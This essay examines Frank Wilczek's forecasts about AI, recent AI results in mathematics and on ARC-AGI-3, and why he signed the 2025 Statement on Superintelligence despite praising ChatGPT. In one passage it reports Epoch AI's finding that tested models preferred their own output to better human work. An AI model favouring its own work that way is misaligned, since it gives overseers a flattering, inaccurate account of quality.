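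AI has advanced far in mathematics. The blogger djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months during a wave of AI results, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. GeekRadar, in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026), reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem about the possible shapes of space. Terence Tao and colleagues, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), accepted that AI can solve major problems but said the real goal of mathematics is understanding.

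In 2019 Wilczek thought the main thing AI lacked was the ability to "learn from the world" by interacting with it, so proofs are not the best test of his forecast. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing that ability, because it places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and the model has to work out the rules by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports that at launch humans could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

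By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). One apparent gap between people and machines had thus mostly closed in eight months. These environments are much simpler than a kitchen or a busy street, so the scores do not show that machines can learn from the physical world as children do.

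AI models do less well on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and operations (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

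Wilczek has noticed similar weaknesses. In a more recent interview with Charitos, in *Frank Wilczek in Conversation*, he said that a system like ChatGPT does not notice its own mistakes or surprise its user with questions. He thought the real milestone would be an AI that "invents the game of chess" instead of just playing it. He did not consider the present limits fundamental and expected machines to develop curiosity "eventually", but again he gave no date.

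Wilczek has not been proved wrong on timing, because superintelligence does not exist yet. If "decades" means at least two, his forecast would fail if superintelligence appeared before 2039, and it cannot be confirmed until then. "Centuries" now looks very hard to defend, and even two decades looks long. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, as Digg (November 2026) reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than overtaking everyone, and the company Legg co-founded is trying to build it, but few people who expected centuries would have given such odds.

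If Wilczek meant only a singularity created by quantum computers, the recent results hardly affect his forecast, since these systems run on ordinary chips. There is also little sign so far of the runaway self-improvement that a singularity requires. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The evidence is mixed, though. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

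His prediction of coexistence has held up best. People and several kinds of AI now work together every day, and about 88 per cent of the code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. But seven years of coexistence is weak evidence that it will last several decades, particularly when the machines have changed so much in the last year.

Wilczek also expected institutions to have time to adapt, and so far they are struggling to keep up. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. None is law, and most of the measures in one of them would take 18 months to start. The leading models took less than half that time to go from under 1 per cent to 70 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In 2019 Wilczek was hopeful about living with machine minds because he thought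 people would have decades to learn how. If they have only a few years, his argument gives them a reason to want more time.

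## Did he sign the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and how does that fit his praise of AI?

Wilczek signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The press release from FLI, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, names him among the Nobel laureates who signed. The others it names are the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the astrophysicist John Mather and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize. FLI organised the statement, so its press release is good evidence.

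FLI launched the statement on 22 October 2025, although the press release now carries the date 27 March 2026. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs...* (Nolan, 2025) reported it in Fortune that morning, and FLI's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gives the same day. Wilczek was probably one of the first to sign. The press release gives the number of laureates as five, which matches the four above plus the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The newsletter, written around the end of the month, gives it as eight.

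He does not appear to have explained why he signed, either at the time or in 2026. The press release quotes 13 people, including the actor Stephen Fry and Prince Harry, but not Wilczek. Readers can only infer his reasons from the text he signed and from his other writing and remarks.

### What did he sign?

In a one-sentence statement, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". They want it to last at least until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably.

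Both conditions have to hold, so even if researchers proved that some design was safe, the prohibition would stand until the public supported building it. The signatories rule out ending the prohibition before both conditions hold, but they don't promise to end it afterward. They also don't say who would judge whether scientists agree, how much public support counts as strong, or which public they mean.

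On the last point, FLI released a US poll with the statement. In it, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This goes beyond the poll, because a person can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to win a regulated race.

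FLI said that it was not against AI in general. In a note above the text of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, it wrote that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". It contrasted these tools with superintelligence, which many leading companies say they want to build in the coming decade. Its listed worries about superintelligence ranged from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction. The press release describes beneficial AI as controllable tools that solve specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education.

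General chatbots don't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins is clearly a tool. But a chatbot such as ChatGPT can draft a letter, write software and work on a proof, so it isn't built for a specific problem, and it isn't superintelligence either. Companies are trying to reach superintelligence largely by improving these general models. A prohibition on "development" would therefore have to start at some point in a continuous series of products, and the signatories did not say where.

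FLI has also defined superintelligence in two ways. In the note, it significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the press release, it outperforms them at "most" cognitive tasks, a much lower bar. A system that beat everyone at 60 per cent of cognitive tasks and was hopeless at the rest would meet only the second definition, and it might arrive years before one that met the first.

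Stuart Russell, a signatory and Wilczek's co-author in 2014, denied that the proposal was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. He is right that a prohibition that can be lifted is milder than a permanent one, but his description leaves out the public, who could keep the prohibition in place however good the safety measures were. FLI itself used the word "ban" in the title of its newsletter.

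Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had advised the White House earlier in 2025, objected on X that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work, and that it would be very difficult to put into practice. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that is itself worried about human extinction from AI, reported his objection in its newsletter, along with a reply from the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that statements of consensus are useful because they motivate people to work out the details.

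Ball's objection is serious. Nobody can inspect a superintelligence that does not exist, so a prohibition has to apply to existing things such as chips, data centres and the training of particular models. Someone would have to decide in advance which training runs might lead to superintelligence, and rival governments would have to trust each other's inspectors. Alexander's reply fairly describes what a one-sentence statement can do, but the details may not follow. Wilczek had already signed one call for a ban whose details had still not been worked out ten years later.

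### Had he called for a ban before?

In July 2015 Wilczek signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, which FLI also organised. Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban On AI Weapons* names him among more than a thousand signatories, and the list that Portside reprinted with the letter also includes him. The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", but excludes cruise missiles and drones whose targets a human chooses. By signing it, Wilczek asked for a ban himself, which he had not done in the 2014 article.

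The signatories thought such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", and that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race would be virtually inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no rare or expensive materials. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant army to mass-produce and for terrorists and dictators to buy on the black market. The signatories cited the agreements against chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists had broadly supported, as a precedent for a ban.

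In the year the letter appeared, Wilczek also published his own reason for fearing military AI, which was that a soldier's virtues could turn into paranoia in a machine. That argument is not in the letter. There, the danger comes from people who would use obedient weapons for assassination, repression and ethnic cleansing. He evidently agreed with the letter's conclusion, and he may have agreed with its reasoning too, but nobody could have worked out his own argument from it. We should be just as cautious about inferring his reasons for signing the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which contains even less argument.

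Wilczek had combined enthusiasm for AI with support for a ban before. The 2015 signatories wrote that AI had "great potential to benefit humanity in many ways", and they wanted a ban partly because a public backlash against AI weapons might put those benefits at risk. The 2025 call differs in seeking to ban a level of ability rather than a particular use. Engineers can usually tell whether they are building a weapon, but a level of ability is harder to separate from ordinary progress.

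The Register named him as a signatory of FLI's January 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. FLI's page for the letter doesn't list him among the prominent signatories, but that list is a selection from more than 8,000 people, so it doesn't contradict The Register. It is unclear whether he endorsed the principles from FLI's 2017 Asilomar conference or FLI's March 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

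In May 2023 Hinton, Russell, Tegmark and hundreds of others signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Wilczek is not among the names shown on a 31 May copy of the list. His absence is weak evidence that he disagreed, because he may not have been asked or may have signed later.

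One interview offers a small sign that AI was not his top worry in this period. Some time after he won the 2022 Templeton Prize, the publisher of Science News asked him what was keeping him up at night. He said that thinking about nuclear war had literally kept him up, and then talked about climate change and the political power of people who own fossil fuels. He did not mention AI, but this was a single question at the end of an interview about his life and work, and he may have just mentioned what he had been reading about.

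### What has he praised?

In October 2024 Wilczek published two columns on AI in the South China Morning Post, on consecutive days. A list of his columns gives their titles as "From physics to mind: where AI really came from" and "A Beautiful, Artificial Mind". Hinton and John Hopfield had won the Nobel Prize in Physics that month for work on neural networks, which may well have prompted the columns. "Beautiful" is high praise from Wilczek, who called one of his own books *A Beautiful Question*, but the titles don't show whether he discussed risks. The three later columns on the list, which runs to March 2025, are about quantum physics and seashells.

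His interview with Charitos is much better evidence, but it cannot show how he felt after signing, because the conversation may have taken place before then. The interview appeared in the newsletter of the experimental physics department at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *A word from the EP Department Head* (2025), which opened the December issue, the departing head recommended it as holiday reading. The CERN EP Newsletter reported on a council meeting of 12 December in the same issue, so the interview was probably published in the second half of December, about two months after the statement.

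Wilczek told Charitos that he makes a point of working with ChatGPT every day and that it has changed his life. Writing had become "a much less lonely activity", because he could test ideas on the system and explore where they led. He could move between disciplines far more efficiently. He felt smarter, with a better memory, quicker access to the literature and several perspectives on a question almost at once. He saw this as a continuation of the abacus and the calculator, but now "reaching a new level".

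Overall, Wilczek thought AI was "a very positive development". His only caveats were that there were dangers and that "This can be abused." The danger he named was misuse by people, not machines escaping human control.

When Charitos asked about curiosity, Wilczek said that a machine that could invent chess would be closer to "artificial wisdom" than to artificial intelligence. He saw faint hints of this in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. He expected "synthetic intelligences" to develop curiosity and "a degree of self-awareness", and thought they might then be drawn to beauty as a guide to truth, as he has been in physics.

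Asked whether machines would really appreciate beauty and symmetry, Wilczek answered, "If we teach them to, yes." This is consistent with his older view that machines get their goals from the people who make them. But a taste for beauty would not make a machine safe. Plenty of people have loved music or mathematics and treated others terribly, and a machine could find the laws of physics beautiful without caring about humans at all.

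### Do the praise and the prohibition fit together?

Most of what Wilczek praised in the interview falls outside the prohibition. He likes ChatGPT because it helps him remember, read and write, and he could keep using it under the prohibition. It is a little awkward that he relies every day on a product of one of the companies in the race, but using today's model does not commit him to wanting whatever the company builds next.

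His welcome of synthetic minds is harder to reconcile with his signature. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because a mind can be curious and self-aware without being superintelligent. A six-year-old is very much both, but does not outperform adults at many cognitive tasks, and the statement would not prohibit a machine like that. But since 2006 Wilczek has predicted that machines will surpass the human brain, and he has sounded fairly comfortable about it. He is therefore looking forward to a kind of machine that he has asked governments to prohibit for now.

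Wilczek may have signed because AI was advancing much faster than he had expected. In 2019 he called it fortunate that the crossover would take decades or more, since people and machines would need that time to develop a shared morality. Someone who believed this would have good reason to support a delay when progress sped up, and no reason to stop welcoming what comes after it. This reading seems to me the most plausible because it explains both the signature and the warmth of the interview without assuming that he privately changed his mind. It is still an inference, because Wilczek has not made the connection himself.

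Wilczek's own ideas also point to a difficulty with the statement, which requires scientists to agree that superintelligence will be safe before anyone builds it. He thinks that nobody can program morality and that machines will have to learn it from experience, as people do. If so, it is unclear how scientists could be confident about a machine that has not yet had that experience. They might raise less capable machines first and hope that the lessons carry over to more capable ones. But whether the lessons would carry over is one of the main things researchers disagree about, so a prohibition that waited for consensus on it could last a very long time.

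The word "controllably" also fits awkwardly with Wilczek's views. He has written of "our evolutionary successors" and objected to treating machines as "them" rather than as part of society, so he seems unlikely to want curious, self-aware minds to remain under control for ever. By contrast, Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" in the press release, and Prince Harry wanted AI to "serve humanity, not replace it". However, Wilczek signed one sentence and is not responsible for what the other signatories said about it.

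A less flattering possibility is that he signed mainly out of loyalty to FLI. His ties to it are old, and every open letter on AI that he is known to have signed came from there. Signing a one-sentence statement also takes very little effort. If he still believed that superintelligence was many decades away, he would have seen almost no downside to prohibiting something that nobody could build yet. I would not put much weight on this explanation, because his 2015 signature matched a fear that he had set out independently, so he clearly meant it at least that time.

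Or he may have become seriously frightened of losing control of AI. That would help explain why he signed a statement much stronger than anything he had signed about AI in general before. But if he were that frightened, he would probably have said more about the dangers in the interview than that people can abuse the technology. However, Charitos had asked him about partnership between humans and machines, at the end of a long conversation about physics.
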